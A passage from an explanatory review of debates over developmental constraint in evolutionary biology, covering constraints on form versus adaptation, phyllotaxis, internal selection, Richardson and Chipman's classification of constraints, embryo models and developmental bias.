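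This bias falls between the two ends of the continuum. Like a universal constraint, it comes from physics, in this case the physics of folding, and applies to every lineage that uses RNA. But no physical law forbids the rare shapes, and a chemist could in principle make a sequence that folds into one. Fusco's definition would put the bias nearer the universal end than the 1985 paper's idea of bindingness would, because he considers where a constraint comes from and how long it could last, rather than whether a single exception is possible.

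Dingle and colleagues compare their result with the five digits of land vertebrates. They think that if evolution started again, some other number of digits might become standard, because five probably reflects the particular history of one ancestral lineage. But they expect much the same RNA shapes to evolve again. More time would add some rarer shapes, though each modest addition would take many times longer than the last. The prediction depends on life again using RNA built from the same four units, which might itself be an accident of history, like life's use of the L form of amino acids.

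Dingle and colleagues also contrast the RNA bias with Kleiber's law, which states that an organism's metabolic rate, the speed at which it uses energy, rises with the 3/4 power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another therefore uses energy only about 1,000 times as fast. This pattern extends across 27 orders of magnitude in mass, but they attribute it to organisms adapting within physical limits, whereas the RNA bias affects which shapes arise before selection can act on them.

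## Constraints on adaptation and constraints on form, 1988 to 1994

By 1991 biologists were using "constraint" for so many things that Antonovics and van Tienderen titled an article *Ontoecogenophyloconstraints? The Chaos of Constraint Terminology*. The first word strings together prefixes for development, ecology, genes and ancestry. One phrase that perplexed them was "selective constraint", meaning selection that restrains genetic drift. Amundson thought the phrase made sense. Selection restrains drift much as development restrains selection, so anyone who calls something a constraint has to say which process it restrains.

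In 1994 Amundson argued that the two sides in the dispute over developmental constraint meant different things by "constraint". Neo-Darwinians usually meant a constraint on adaptation, which is anything that keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it could be. Developmental biologists meant a constraint on form, which is a restriction on the forms development can build, whatever their fitness. He compared this with the word "mutation" before the Modern Synthesis, when Mendelian geneticists and Darwinian naturalists used it in different senses and misunderstood each other's theories. He thought both disputes were about more than words. In the dispute over constraint, neo-Darwinians wanted to explain why organisms suit their surroundings, while developmental biologists wanted to explain how bodies come to have their shapes.

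### Two ways of finding a constraint

Amundson took his example of the first meaning from *Foraging Theory* (1986), in which David Stephens and John Krebs describe how to model an animal's search for food. The modeller specifies the choice the animal faces, a currency for comparing the options (such as energy gained per hour), and the constraints on what the animal can do or gain. The modeller then calculates the best behaviour and compares it with what the animal does.

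Suppose a bird has plenty of two kinds of berry, equally common and equally quick to eat. One kind contains 6 units of energy and the other 2, so a bird that ate only the richer kind would average 6 units per berry. If the bird averages 4, the modeller looks for a constraint that the model left out, and might find that the bird cannot tell the two kinds apart. Such a bird can do no better than 4, so its behaviour is optimal once the model includes this constraint.

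This method could explain away any failed prediction, because a biologist can always propose another constraint. It is sound if someone tests the proposed constraint separately, for example by checking the bird's eyesight. To apply the method to anatomy, a biologist would first show that a feature is less than optimal and then trace the shortfall to something unchangeable in development. Stephens and Krebs concluded that biologists need adaptationist models even to identify constraints, because without a design hypothesis there would be "no basis for postulating any kind of constraint".

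Amundson replies that this is plainly false of constraints on form. Developmental biologists use what they know about how a limb grows to work out which arrangements of digits are forbidden. J. D. Murray likewise derived limits on mammals' coat patterns from a model of how the patterns form. Alberch and Gale's colchicine experiments are another example.

### Spiral leaves

Amundson's main example is phyllotaxis, the arrangement of leaves around a stem. In the most common spiral, each new leaf appears about 137.5° from the one before. This angle, called the golden angle, divides a circle so that the ratio of the smaller arc to the larger equals the ratio of the larger arc to the whole circle.

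Botanists often describe the arrangement of leaves on a mature stem as a fraction of a turn. In a 2/5 pattern, each leaf is two-fifths of a turn (144°) from the last, so the sixth leaf is directly above the first. *The unified rule of phyllotaxis explaining both spiral and non-spiral arrangements* gives the usual fractions as 1/3, 2/5, 3/8 and so on. Their numerators and denominators come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A pine cone might have 5 spirals in one direction and 8 in the other, and a large sunflower head might have 89 and 144. Intermediate patterns are rare, which suggests a constraint.

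The nineteenth-century mathematician Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, thought the golden angle was an adaptation for catching light. Because the angle is an irrational fraction of a circle, no leaf exactly covers a lower one when the sun is overhead. D'Arcy Thompson, who wrote a classic book on the mathematics of growth, objected that any irrational fraction would do the same. He added that low-numbered patterns, in which leaves overlap often, are much more common than the high-numbered ones that come closest to the golden angle.

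Thompson's first objection needs a qualification. Because leaves have width, they would still lie nearly on top of one another at an angle very close to a third of a turn. But later simulations support his conclusion. Strauss, Lempe and colleagues (2019), in *Phyllotaxis*, gave virtual plants up to 30 leaves, tried every angle from 0° to 180° in steps of a quarter of a degree, and measured how much leaf area was exposed to light from above. Angles such as 120° and 180° did badly because the leaves stacked in columns. The golden angle, about 137.5°, did as well as any, but so did several others, including 99.5° and 151.1°, which are less common in nature. Light capture alone therefore doesn't explain why plants use the golden angle so often.

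In 1988 the botanist Niklas used simulations to find out how much light a plant loses when its leaves grow in a poor pattern. The pattern significantly affected light capture in rosettes, plants whose leaves spread from a very short stem. But when he adjusted the tilt of the leaves or the length of stem between them, model plants with different patterns could catch equal amounts of light. According to Amundson, there was evidence that selection can change leaf tilt and stem length more easily than it can change the pattern, and that development does not link them to the pattern in a way that would prevent the adjustment. Niklas therefore called the pattern a "limiting factor" and denied that it was a developmental constraint in the strict sense.

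Compensation of this kind seems realistic for tall plants. *Analyzing the Impact of Greenhouse Planting Strategy and Plant Architecture*, which simulates greenhouse tomatoes, found that an angle of 180° reduced the light a plant intercepted by about 2.2 per cent, while adding 4 centimetres of stem between leaves increased the light intercepted by nearly 10.5 per cent. A rosette has hardly any stem to lengthen, so it has fewer ways to make up for a poor angle. Equal light doesn't guarantee equal fitness, since a longer stem takes material to build.

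Mitchison (1977), in *Phyllotaxis and the Fibonacci Series*, had asked why plants have these patterns at all. New leaves form in a ring just below the growing tip of the stem. Mitchison supposed that the tip and the existing leaves release an inhibitor, a substance that stops other leaves from forming near them. Each new leaf starts at the first spot where the concentration of inhibitor falls below a threshold. Neighbouring leaves therefore end up a roughly fixed distance apart, like equal discs packed on the surface of a cylinder. The Fibonacci numbers follow from this packing as the tip widens:

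1. Count backwards from the newest leaf, which is leaf 0. On a narrow stem, leaf 0 touches leaf 1 on one side and leaf 2 on the other.
2. As the tip widens, the vertical distance between successive leaves shrinks, and older leaves come closer to leaf 0.
3. Because the pattern is regular, leaf 3 is placed relative to leaf 1 as leaf 2 is to leaf 0, so those two touch. For the same reason, leaf 3 touches leaf 2. It sits in the notch between them, and no other leaf can reach leaf 0 first.
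4. Once the stem is wide enough, leaf 3 touches leaf 0 and takes the place of leaf 1. Leaf 0 now touches leaves 2 and 3.
5. By the same reasoning, the next leaf to touch it is leaf 5, then leaf 8. Each new number is the sum of the previous two.

The stem has to widen by a factor of about 1.6 for each change, so it widens roughly fourfold in going from contacts 1 and 2 to contacts 5 and 8. As the stem widens, the angle between successive leaves settles towards 137.5°.

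There is good evidence for some kind of spacing mechanism. When experimenters isolated a young leaf with a cut, the next leaf formed closer to the cut than usual, as though the cut had blocked an influence from the older leaf. The influence may not be an inhibitor, since Mitchison acknowledged that leaves competing for some substance would produce the same patterns. Which mechanism is at work may not matter much, because his computer model produced Fibonacci patterns for every steepness of inhibitor gradient he tried. A later simulation in the Max Planck Institute for Biology's *Phyllotaxis* combines an inhibitor with the plant hormone auxin, and the golden angle is also stable there over a wide range of settings.

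If a plant's early leaves instead put leaf 0 in contact with leaves 1 and 3, the same additions give 4, 7 and 11, and the angle approaches 99.5°. Mitchison traced these rarer spirals to unusual arrangements of the first leaves. His model therefore explains a strong bias without ruling out the alternatives. It depends on most spirals starting with contacts 1 and 2, a beginning he called "perhaps the most common".

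Mitchison and Niklas can both be right. Mitchison explained how the pattern arises without referring to the function of leaves, while Niklas took the pattern as given and worked out its effect on light capture. In Amundson's terms, the pattern is a constraint on form that need not be a constraint on adaptation.

Niklas defended his narrower use of "constraint" by saying that a limiting factor leaves some flexibility in development. Amundson answers that the flexibility is in the stem and the tilt of the leaves, while the pattern stays fixed. The only reason to group these features is that they jointly determine how much light the plant catches, so Niklas had built adaptation into his test. Amundson also notes that Niklas cited Alberch in support, although neither Alberch's definition nor the 1985 one mentions adaptation. Niklas's conclusion is reasonable when he limits it to "the perspective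 of photobiology", but it does not rule out the pattern being a developmental constraint in the 1985 sense.

### When a limit on form reduces adaptation

A constraint on form becomes a constraint on adaptation only if some forbidden form would have been fitter than the permitted ones. Let *w*(*x*) be the fitness of form *x* in a particular environment, and let *P* be the set of forms that development can produce. The constraint reduces potential adaptation only if, for some *x* outside *P*,

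*w*(*x*) > the highest *w* in *P*

If the best form that development permits has a fitness of 1.00 and the best form it rules out would have a fitness of 0.90, the constraint on form does not limit adaptation. If the climate then changes so that the ruled-out form would have a fitness of 1.10, the same constraint on form becomes a constraint on adaptation, although the embryos develop as before. Whether there is a constraint on adaptation therefore depends partly on the environment, and an embryologist cannot find out by studying embryos alone.

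Amundson distinguishes three views that bear on how often constraints on form reduce adaptation. According to neutralism, many features make no difference to fitness, so many constraints on form should be harmless. A neutral feature may be universal because development produces no alternative. Genetic drift, which biologists often equate with neutralism, can't explain such a case, because it explains only how one of several available variants can replace the others by chance.

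Soft adaptationism is the view that every feature affects fitness, or would if there were variants to compare. A soft adaptationist can accept that there are constraints on form and expect them to limit fitness. Amundson says that on this view a constraint on form is probably also a constraint on adaptation. It may not be, because the forbidden forms could be less fit than the permitted ones. Suppose there are 100 conceivable forms, all with different fitness, and development permits 10 of them for reasons unrelated to fitness. The chance that the fittest form is forbidden is then 90 per cent. The chance is lower if past selection has shaped development so that it tends to produce useful forms.

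Hard adaptationism adds to soft adaptationism the historical claim that selection explains why each feature exists and has overcome any developmental constraint in its way. In Alberch's plot of clustered forms, a hard adaptationist would expect each cluster to sit exactly on a fitness peak. A soft adaptationist who accepts strong constraints would expect only a loose match, and a neutralist would expect large flat areas without peaks. Amundson considers soft adaptationism fairly uncontroversial. Developmental biologists dispute the historical claim that hard adaptationism adds.

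That claim is hard to refute with a single example such as the leaf patterns. Even if 99.5° and 137.5° are equally good for catching light, a hard adaptationist can look for another function that favours 137.5°. *Biophysical optimality of the golden angle in phyllotaxis* rejects the light explanation and proposes that the golden angle minimises the energy a plant needs to change its leaf arrangement as it grows, for instance to connect the vessels that supply the leaves. *Evolutionary origins of Fibonacci phyllotaxis in land plants* argues that spiral patterns spread the water-carrying tissue more effectively through the stem. It also describes it as puzzling that distantly related plants with very different growing tips share the same patterns. This is less puzzling under Mitchison's model, in which many spacing mechanisms lead to the same result.

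An adaptive explanation may also be correct about a different part of the system. It is easy to see why selection would favour a mechanism that keeps new leaves apart. Strauss and colleagues think selection more likely acted on this positioning mechanism than on a particular angle. If so, the mechanism is an adaptation and the Fibonacci numbers are a by-product.

### Fitness comparisons with forms that never exist

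Field observation compares existing variants, so it cannot measure the fitness of a form that development never produces. Amundson concludes that biologists must reason hypothetically about such forms, and that this is much harder in some cases than in others. Immunity to a disease that kills the young would presumably always be an advantage. But all four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and he sees little prospect of finding out whether two would have been better. A two-boned limb would also need different muscles, joints and nerves, and there is no obvious way to decide which version to compare with the real limb.

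The leaf simulations suggest that such comparisons are possible when the form is simple and its function is easy to calculate. Strauss and colleagues could include angles that plants rarely or never use because overlap can be calculated from geometry. The ranking also stayed the same when they moved the light source, which reduced the total light but did not change the best angles. Their simulations are therefore good evidence about which angles expose the most leaf area.

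They are weaker evidence about fitness. Strauss and colleagues point out that too much light can overheat a leaf or damage it chemically. In their model, a long leaf stalk also catches more light, but it might make a real plant less stable. To show that an unused angle would be fitter overall, someone would have to model all the important drawbacks, including those involving the stem and its vessels. If the model leaves one out, development may seem to rule out a fit form that selection would have removed anyway.

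In thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, about a fifth of leaves deviate by 15° or more from 137.5°, which qualifies Amundson's statement that the patterns don't vary within a species. The simulations predict that plants with less regular leaf angles catch less light, and experimenters could in principle use this natural variation to check whether such plants grow worse. But they couldn't learn from occasional deviations of 15° what would happen if every leaf followed a consistent spiral at some other angle.

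Constraints on adaptation are often harder to establish than constraints on form. For either kind, a biologist must know what development can produce, but for a constraint on adaptation, the biologist must also estimate how well a missing form would have fared. It is therefore odd to treat adaptationist research as the only way to discover constraints.

### The closed black box

An adaptationist can accept all this and still say that only the effects on adaptation matter to evolution. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins listed reasons why organisms are imperfectly adapted. The environment may have changed too recently for selection to have caught up, or it may vary from place to place. Some materials are unavailable, so birds cannot grow titanium wings. The necessary genetic variation may also be missing, a category that includes developmental constraints. Dawkins accepted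 that embryology limits what can evolve, but he could make his argument without knowing how embryos work.

There is a reasonable case for leaving embryology out of explanations of adaptation. Biologists can use the breeder's equation to predict how a trait will change in the next generation without studying embryos. If a plant's leaf pattern has no effect on fitness, its origin may interest botanists, but it doesn't explain why some plants leave more offspring than others.

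Amundson replies that this keeps the "black box" of development closed. If development matters only because it reduces the available variation, then a variant that embryos cannot produce is no different from one that has failed to appear by chance. Embryology then has the same standing as the study of earthquakes or ice ages, which affect evolution but whose workings evolutionary biologists can ignore. He compares this view with behaviourism, the school of psychology that related stimuli to responses and considered the processes in between irrelevant to explaining behaviour.

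Whether a form is absent by chance or because of how development works matters most over long periods. A rare mutation will probably occur eventually, but a form that embryos cannot build will not appear however much time passes. Since the form is missing today in either case, a biologist needs to know something about how development generates variants to predict which ones will be available to selection thousands of generations from now.

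The adaptationist meaning defines a constraint as a loss of adaptation, so it also excludes restrictions on form that help. If development links several parts of an animal, they cannot change independently, but they can change together without selection having to alter each one separately, which may make useful change easier. Under the adaptationist meaning, a helpful link like this is not a constraint, even if it restricts form as strictly as a harmful one does. At the 1981 Dahlem conference, one group reported that whenever someone mentioned a "constraint", someone else called it an "evolutionary opportunity" and a third person brought up "flexibility".

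Amundson did not claim that these arguments settled the matter. Scientists often make progress by setting a difficult process aside, as Darwin did when he wrote *On the Origin of Species* without knowing how inheritance works. But biologists before the Modern Synthesis agreed they needed a theory of inheritance, whereas most neo-Darwinians in 1994 saw no such need for a theory of development. Amundson thought it was up to developmental biologists to show that evolution could not be explained without one, and he left open whether they would succeed.

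## Generative constraint, selective constraint and internal selection

The 1985 definition and Amundson's constraint on form both depend on which forms development can produce. Neither makes clear how to classify a case in which embryos that start to grow a certain unusual body always die before hatching, so there are no adults of that kind. A biologist could call the absence of these adults a constraint, because development cannot produce them, or a result of selection, because development produced a variant embryo that selection removed.

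Biologists usually treat selection and constraint as different explanations. *Why don't zebras have machine guns* traces this habit to Gould and Lewontin, who contrasted adaptation driven by selection with developmental and other constraints as distinct causes of evolution. Later authors divided constraint into generative constraint, which limits which variants arise, and selective constraint, which limits which of them survive. A variant that dies as an embryo seems to fit either description.

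### Selection for parts that work together

Fusco credits the idea of internal selection to L. L. Whyte's *Internal Factors in Evolution* (1965). Internal selection depends on how well an organism's own parts work together, whereas most textbook cases of selection depend on the surroundings. For example, a dark moth survives better than a pale one on sooty bark and worse on clean bark.

Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The logic of monsters*. In vertebrate embryos, a rod of tissue called the notochord lies beneath the future spinal cord and releases a protein called Sonic hedgehog. The spinal cord needs this signal to develop properly, as do the somites, the blocks of tissue beside it that become vertebrae and muscle. An embryo with too weak a signal dies before maturity, very probably in any environment, so internal selection most likely keeps the signal at its usual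 level. This is stabilising selection, but a weak signal is harmful because other parts of the embryo depend on it, not because of predators or climate.

In 1993 Kern Reeve and Paul Sherman used deaths of this kind to redefine developmental constraint. They pointed out that selection maintains many of the features that critics of adaptationism had presented as constraints. They defined a phenotype as developmentally constrained when the alternatives would seriously disrupt the original course of development and so make the organism less viable, a definition that Cao and colleagues quote. This makes developmental constraint a form of selection, which settles much of the old dispute in the neo-Darwinians' favour by definition.

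Cao and colleagues reject this as too narrow for a general definition. Development may also limit which variants arise at all. A possible example is skin that buckles into either a hair follicle or a feather. If it never stops halfway, there is no halfway embryo that could have low viability.

In *The Origin of Animal Body Plans* (1997), Wallace Arthur proposed a way to recognise internal selection in practice, which Reeve and Sherman's definition doesn't provide. In the passage that Fusco quotes, internal selection occurs when carriers of different versions of a gene differ in fitness because their internal coordination differs. Arthur expected such fitness differences to stay roughly the same across a wide range of environments. A biologist could therefore test for internal selection by raising carriers of each version in several environments and comparing how many offspring they leave.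 If carriers of a new version leave 40 per cent fewer offspring in warm water, cold water and crowded tanks, internal selection is the likely cause, whereas if they do badly in cold water but well in warm water, the difference depends on the environment.

The effect of poor internal coordination can depend on the environment. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, and without treatment it damages the brain. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the damage, so the effect of this internal fault depends on food. A fitness difference may look constant only because it was measured in too few environments.

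Internal selection can act on adults as well as embryos. In 2000 Günter Wagner and Kurt Schwenk described evolutionarily stable configurations, groups of features that depend on one another to do a job. Schwenk and Wagner (2001), in *Function and the Evolution of Phenotypic Stability*, explain that selection acts on each feature in such a group according to what it contributes to the whole. This part of selection "travels with the organism wherever it goes", so it can keep the features the same while the environment changes. For example, iguanian lizards, a group that includes iguanas and chameleons, seize food with the tongue, and a tongue that gripped less well would presumably be a handicap in any habitat.

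Trade-offs can strengthen this effect. A feature with two functions may be unable to improve at one without getting worse at the other. Schwenk and Wagner call some of these features keystone characters, because so many others depend on them that a trade-off in one can keep the whole group stable.

Whether selection is internal does not depend on whether it acts before birth. A lizard with a poor tongue hatches and then feeds badly. This is not a failure of production, although its cause is as internal as a weak Sonic hedgehog signal. Schwenk and Wagner also warn that a pattern across a family tree is not in itself evidence of a particular process. A feature may have stayed the same in many habitats because of internal selection, or because the alternatives never arose.

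### One fly embryo, two explanations

Fusco illustrates the overlap with the fruit fly's Bithorax complex, a cluster of genes that help determine what each segment of the body becomes. A normal fly has legs on the three segments of its thorax and none on its abdomen. If a mutation deletes the whole complex, the embryo is normal from the head to the second segment of the thorax, but then repeats that segment all the way to the rear and never hatches.

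This could count as internal selection, because the change does not fit the rest of the gene network and so the embryo dies. It could also count as a developmental constraint, because the way flies give each segment its identity produces no adults with legs on the abdomen. As Fusco puts it, internal selection describes the cause and constraint the consequence of the same phenomenon, so citing the embryo as evidence for both counts it twice.

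Biologists usually compare the adults in a population, but Fusco's remedy is to compare developmental trajectories, the paths that individuals follow from the start of life. Production ends when a new path begins, typically at fertilisation. He uses the term "reproductive constraint" for any bias affecting which paths can begin. Anything that later changes the mix of paths is sorting, which may be random or depend on the organisms' features. He suspects that biologists group early deaths with constraints partly because most of them study adults.

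On the looser usage, nearly all selection would be a constraint. If selection removes some caterpillars at the first larval stage, it limits the variation available at the second. Fusco accepts that "selection constrains selection" in this sense, but wants to keep it apart from a failure to produce the variants. His classification is as follows:

| Process | What happens | Traditional names |
|---|---|---|
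| Reproductive constraint | Some developmental paths begin less often than others, or never | Developmental constraint, in the strict sense |
| Random sorting | Survival and reproduction differ by chance | Genetic drift among individuals; contingency among populations |
| Environment-dependent selection | Fitness differences depend on the surroundings | Natural (external) selection |
| Largely environment-independent selection | Fitness differences are much the same in all surroundings | Internal selection; also developmental constraint, when it acts during development |

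The fly embryo belongs in the last row, since its path began and then ended because of the embryo's own features. But none of these embryos has begun the longer path from an egg to an adult fly with legs on its abdomen, and none could have followed it if the way their genes interact always kills them. Fusco's definition of reproductive constraint includes the laws by which genes and cells interact, so the missing adult seems to belong in the first row.

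He could reply that the embryo's death already explains why there is no adult, so no second explanation is needed. This is reasonable, but his scheme then classifies what happens to embryos that exist, whereas Alberch wanted to explain why some forms don't exist.

### Whether anything inside the organism does the selecting

Fusco argues that no agent inside the organism does the selecting, although the term "internal selection" suggests one. If an embryo dies because its parts are poorly coordinated, coordination is the trait under selection. Calling it the agent as well would be circular, like saying that a moth's colour selects the moth's colour.

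He also argues that internal selection always reduces to ordinary natural selection. Suppose an organism with one copy of each gene can have version X or x of one gene, and Y or y of another. X works well with Y, and x with y, but the mixed pairs work badly. Let the matched pairs have a fitness of 1 and the mixed pairs 0.5, and let the two genes combine at random. If 90 per cent of the population has Y, carriers of X have an average fitness of 0.95 and carriers of x only 0.55. If 90 per cent has y, these numbers swap. The rest of the genome therefore acts as an environment for each gene. At the level of the organism, though, two combinations are fitter than the other two, and no selection takes place inside any organism.

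Fusco thinks the image of a sieve encourages the mistake. The holes in a sieve set a standard before any sand falls through. Natural selection is more like several chemical reactions competing in one vessel, where the conditions affect which one prevails. Biologists measure fitness afterwards. Even when the outcome is the same in every environment, he says, organisms are still competing in a physical world where they must take in energy and reproduce.

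The circularity argument is sound, but the appeal to the physical world is weaker. Every organism has to take in energy, so on this view no discovery could count as evidence of an internal agent. This weakness matters little, because Fusco still uses the term "internal selection" for selection on coordination.

### Eight kinds of constraint

In *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework* (2003), Michael Richardson and Ariel Chipman divided constraints into generative and selective, with four kinds of each. They use "selective constraint" to mean that selection limits the range of forms, whereas Antonovics and van Tienderen had discussed it as selection that restrains drift. The examples in the last column are not Richardson and Chipman's.

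| Group | Kind | What limits variation | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Historical | The form and patterning mechanisms that a lineage has inherited | Palms' lack of secondary thickening |
| Generative | Developmental buffering | Feedback in development hides the effects of genetic changes | The steady number of bristles in the older row on Hawaiian flies' legs |
| Generative | Genetic | Mutation and recombination produce some genotypes more often than others | A gene that mutates unusually often in one direction |
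| Generative | Physical | Physical properties of the egg, the embryo, its membranes or its surroundings | Embryonic skin that buckles inwards or outwards but never halfway |
| Selective | Horizontal | One pathway serves many processes, so changing it does harm elsewhere | Guinea pigs with two copies of *Px*, which have defects in almost every organ |
| Selective | Vertical | A change at an early stage has many effects on later ones | A weak Sonic hedgehog signal |
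| Selective | Structural | Selection removes forms that exceed a physical limit | A leg too thin to carry the animal's weight |
| Selective | Functional | Different systems have to work together | The tongue of iguanian lizards |

Physics is a generative constraint if it prevents an embryo from growing a form, and a selective one if the embryo can grow the form but the form then fails. The law of the lever, which fitted the 1985 definition poorly, belongs more naturally in the selective group.

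Babies with extra fingers are born, so the limit of five also looks selective if Galis and colleagues are right that the obstacle is harm elsewhere in the body. Galis made a similar argument in 1999 about why nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae. In humans and mice, other numbers are associated with stillbirth, malformations and childhood cancers. Development produces these variants, so at least part of this constraint is selective.

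Richardson and Chipman admit that "a clear distinction cannot always be drawn" between the two groups, but their test does not require one. They look for a mismatch between how often a change has evolved and how often one would expect it to, given the family tree and the selection pressures on the species. *Evolution of the vertebral formulae in mammals* makes a comparison of this kind. Most species of Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, have 20 vertebrae in the chest and lower back instead of 19. Such differences follow lineages in a way one would not expect from selective pressure alone, so the paper concludes that developmental constraints played an important role.

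The comparison cannot show whether the constraint is generative or selective, because the adults would look the same whether carnivore embryos with 19 vertebrae rarely arise or arise and die. Internal selection persists in a lineage across habitats, so it too can produce differences between lineages that don't match differences in habitat. Distinguishing the two kinds of constraint would require examining the embryos.

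### A constraint that changed groups

Galis (2018) reviews a case in which closer study of cells changed the explanation. Specialised animal cells generally cannot divide. Most of them have a cilium, a hair-like projection whose base is part of the centrosome. When a cell divides, it duplicates its centrosome, and the two centrosomes help pull the chromosomes apart. The cell cannot use its centrosome for the cilium and for division at the same time.

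In 1987 Leo Buss proposed that animals inherited a limit of one such organising centre per cell from their single-celled ancestors. Under Richardson and Chipman's scheme, this would be a historical constraint, and therefore generative. Graham Bell objected in 1989 that animal cells can make a second centrosome, since they do so every time they divide. Later work showed that cells occasionally make extra centrosomes. These can pull the chromosomes in several directions, leave cells with the wrong number of chromosomes and perhaps cause cancer. Galis concludes that selection acts strongly against extra centrosomes, so they are unlikely to provide a way round the constraint.

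The review reaches a similar conclusion about long-lasting constraints in general. Absolute constraints on useful forms are rare, and nearly absolute ones arise at stages when so many parts of the embryo interact that almost any mutation does damage somewhere, so selection removes it. But Galis found very few well-documented long-lasting constraints, so the conclusion rests on limited evidence.

### What embryo models can test

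If selection acts from fertilisation onwards, nobody can easily observe what development would do without selection. Cao and colleagues argue that even Alberch's imagined breeding experiment would not have removed it, because selection acts on embryos throughout development. His record of dead embryos would also miss any that died too early to notice.

Cao and colleagues raise the same problem for malformations. Two-headed animals are occasionally born, but three-headed animals apparently never are. Alberch attributed such patterns to how heads develop. But people have recorded only the malformations that survived long enough to be seen, and three-headed embryos might begin to form and die very early. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest adding time to morphospace, so that each embryo appears as a path that may stop at any stage.

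Biologists can now watch some of these paths in the laboratory using stem-cell-based embryo models. These are clumps of stem cells that, under the right culture conditions, organise themselves into something resembling an embryo or part of one. Biologists can grow dozens to thousands of them in one experiment and follow each as it develops, which is hardly possible with embryos in a womb.

Cao and colleagues describe a human embryo model in which the structures from a single experiment fell into three distinct types. Some contained only embryonic tissue, and some only the supporting tissue that normally surrounds an embryo. In the rest, supporting cells surrounded a hollow ball of embryonic cells. The dish contained no predators or rivals, so the result is some evidence for Alberch's view that forms cluster even without external selection. But the clusters may depend partly on which features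 the researchers chose to measure, and internal selection could have removed intermediate forms.

Other models produce forms that nobody had seen in natural embryos. When researchers strongly activated the WNT signalling pathway in a mouse model of the trunk, the model grew too many somites and correspondingly less of the tissue that becomes the spinal cord. The somites were rounder than usual and clustered like a bunch of grapes. The cells can evidently build this arrangement, so its absence from natural embryos does not show that it is impossible. The surrounding tissues may normally prevent it, or embryos that begin to grow this way may die.

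Models could also show internal selection. Mouse trunk models can form somites and the beginnings of a spinal cord without a notochord, but the cord then develops too much like its upper (dorsal) side, which may prevent it from developing further. Cao and colleagues also report that 70 to 95 per cent of attempts succeed for some simpler models, compared with 0.1 to 2 per cent for models of the whole embryo and its supporting tissues. They suggest that internal selection explains the difference, because longer and more complex development has more chances to go wrong.

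The success rates are weak evidence for this. Models in one experiment often start from cells with the same genes, so their differences may not be heritable, and evolution by selection requires heritable differences. Also, many models may fail because the dish lacks something that the mother would supply.

Embryo models can't reproduce, so experiments on them can't show which variants would spread through a population. Their cells are also shaped by past selection, since they come from species that have evolved for hundreds of millions of years. A model may also fail where an embryo would survive, because it lacks tissues that would correct the error. Models are best suited to finding out which early forms cells can begin to build and at what stage each form fails.

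Cao and colleagues expect internal selection to explain many, but not all, apparent limits on production. They add that a true limit on production is harder to establish than internal selection. Selection acts on variants that exist and that someone could in principle find, whereas forms that are never produced can only be imagined.

### The stage that counts as the product

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fly eggs carry the Bithorax deletion and that none of the 10 hatches. A biologist who counts fertilised eggs finds the variant in 1 per cent of them and says that selection removed it. A biologist who counts newly hatched larvae finds no such variant and says that flies don't produce it. For *N* eggs, the expected number of adults with form *x* is

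*N* × *g*(*x*) × *s*₁(*x*) × *s*₂(*x*)

Here *g* is the proportion of eggs that start on the path towards *x*, *s*₁ is their chance of surviving to hatch, and *s*₂ is their chance of then surviving to adulthood. Fusco counts only *g* as production, but someone who studies hatched animals will tend to count *g* and *s*₁ together as production. Both approaches give the same number of adults, so counting adults can't show which is right. To this extent, the line between production and sorting depends on which stage a biologist treats as the product.

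*g* and *s*₁ are separate properties of the organisms, and their values affect what can evolve next. If *g* is 0.01 and *s*₁ is zero, a change elsewhere in development might let some embryos with the new form live, and selection could then act on that form at once. Late limb development may have done this for amphibians with unusual numbers of toes, if Galis and colleagues are right. If *g* is zero, better survival makes no difference, because no embryos have the form. Embryo deaths can also leave parents with fewer offspring, so selection can favour development that fails less often, but a form that never begins to develop has no such effect.

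Fertilisation is a sensible place to draw the line between constraint and selection for questions about whole animals, but other places are possible. Some genes get into more than half of the working sperm by disabling the sperm that lack them. Fusco lists this kind of effect, called meiotic drive, among the biases in what parents transmit, so it is a constraint in his scheme, even though it is selection among the sperm. "Developmental Constraints and Evolution" (1985) likewise treats selection among cells and chromosomes within the body as a source of bias in the variants that organisms produce.

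Even if all selective constraints count as selection, as Reeve and Sherman proposed, adaptationists still need embryology. Someone who knew everything about a fruit fly's food, predators and climate could not explain why no adult has legs on its abdomen. They would also have to know what the Bithorax genes do in the embryo, and why the embryo dies without them.

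## Developmental bias as a direction and constraint as a limit, from 2001

When development produces some variants more often than others, a biologist can describe this as a shortage of the rare forms or a tendency towards the common ones. The word "constraint" draws attention to the shortage. According to *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, researchers in the late twentieth century usually saw the rules of development as affecting evolution only by impeding selection, and this view changed in about 2000.

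In 1989, writing about *Cerion* shells, Stephen Jay Gould had objected to the purely negative meaning of constraint. He argued that constraint also has a positive sense, in which a body's pattern of growth steers evolutionary change in certain directions and so helps to cause it. The link between whorl size and shell shape in *Cerion* fits both senses, since it rules out some shells and makes a population's shells squatter when selection favours large whorls.

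### Developmental drive

In *Developmental drive* (2001), Wallace Arthur, who had also proposed the test for internal selection, gave the positive sense of constraint its own name. He asked whether development is more likely to change in some ways than in others, and called a bias in favour of a kind of change "drive" and a bias against it "constraint". He thought that simple logic made both likely to be common. Suppose there are ten possible kinds of change, and without bias each would make up 10 per cent of new variants. If one kind makes up only 4 per cent, the other nine share 96 per cent, so at least one of them must exceed 10 per cent. The argument depends on what an unbiased supply of variants would be, and biologists disagree about that.

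Arthur's follow-up, *The interaction between developmental bias and natural selection*, began from the number of segments in centipedes and used "developmental bias" as the wider term for both drive and constraint. He thought recent work supported the view that limits on how mutations can alter development at least sometimes help determine the direction of evolution.

The word "drive" can also mislead, because it suggests progress. Arthur's definition covers tendencies to produce useless variants as well as useful ones. Dingle and colleagues use the word more narrowly when they write that the bias in RNA shapes would act as a drive only if the shapes it favours have advantages.

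Nuño de la Rosa and Müller think that people exaggerated the contrast between negative and positive constraint, and that the dispute is largely rhetorical. They argue that neither Alberch nor the 1985 definition treated constraint as only a limitation. They say "developmental bias" became the more fashionable term because it covers both roles more openly. They are right about the definition, which mentions bias before limitation. But the 1985 paper also recommended "extreme caution in claiming that such constraints are responsible for evolutionary trends". It allowed for bias but did not explain how bias could give evolution a direction while selection was also acting.

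### The Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model

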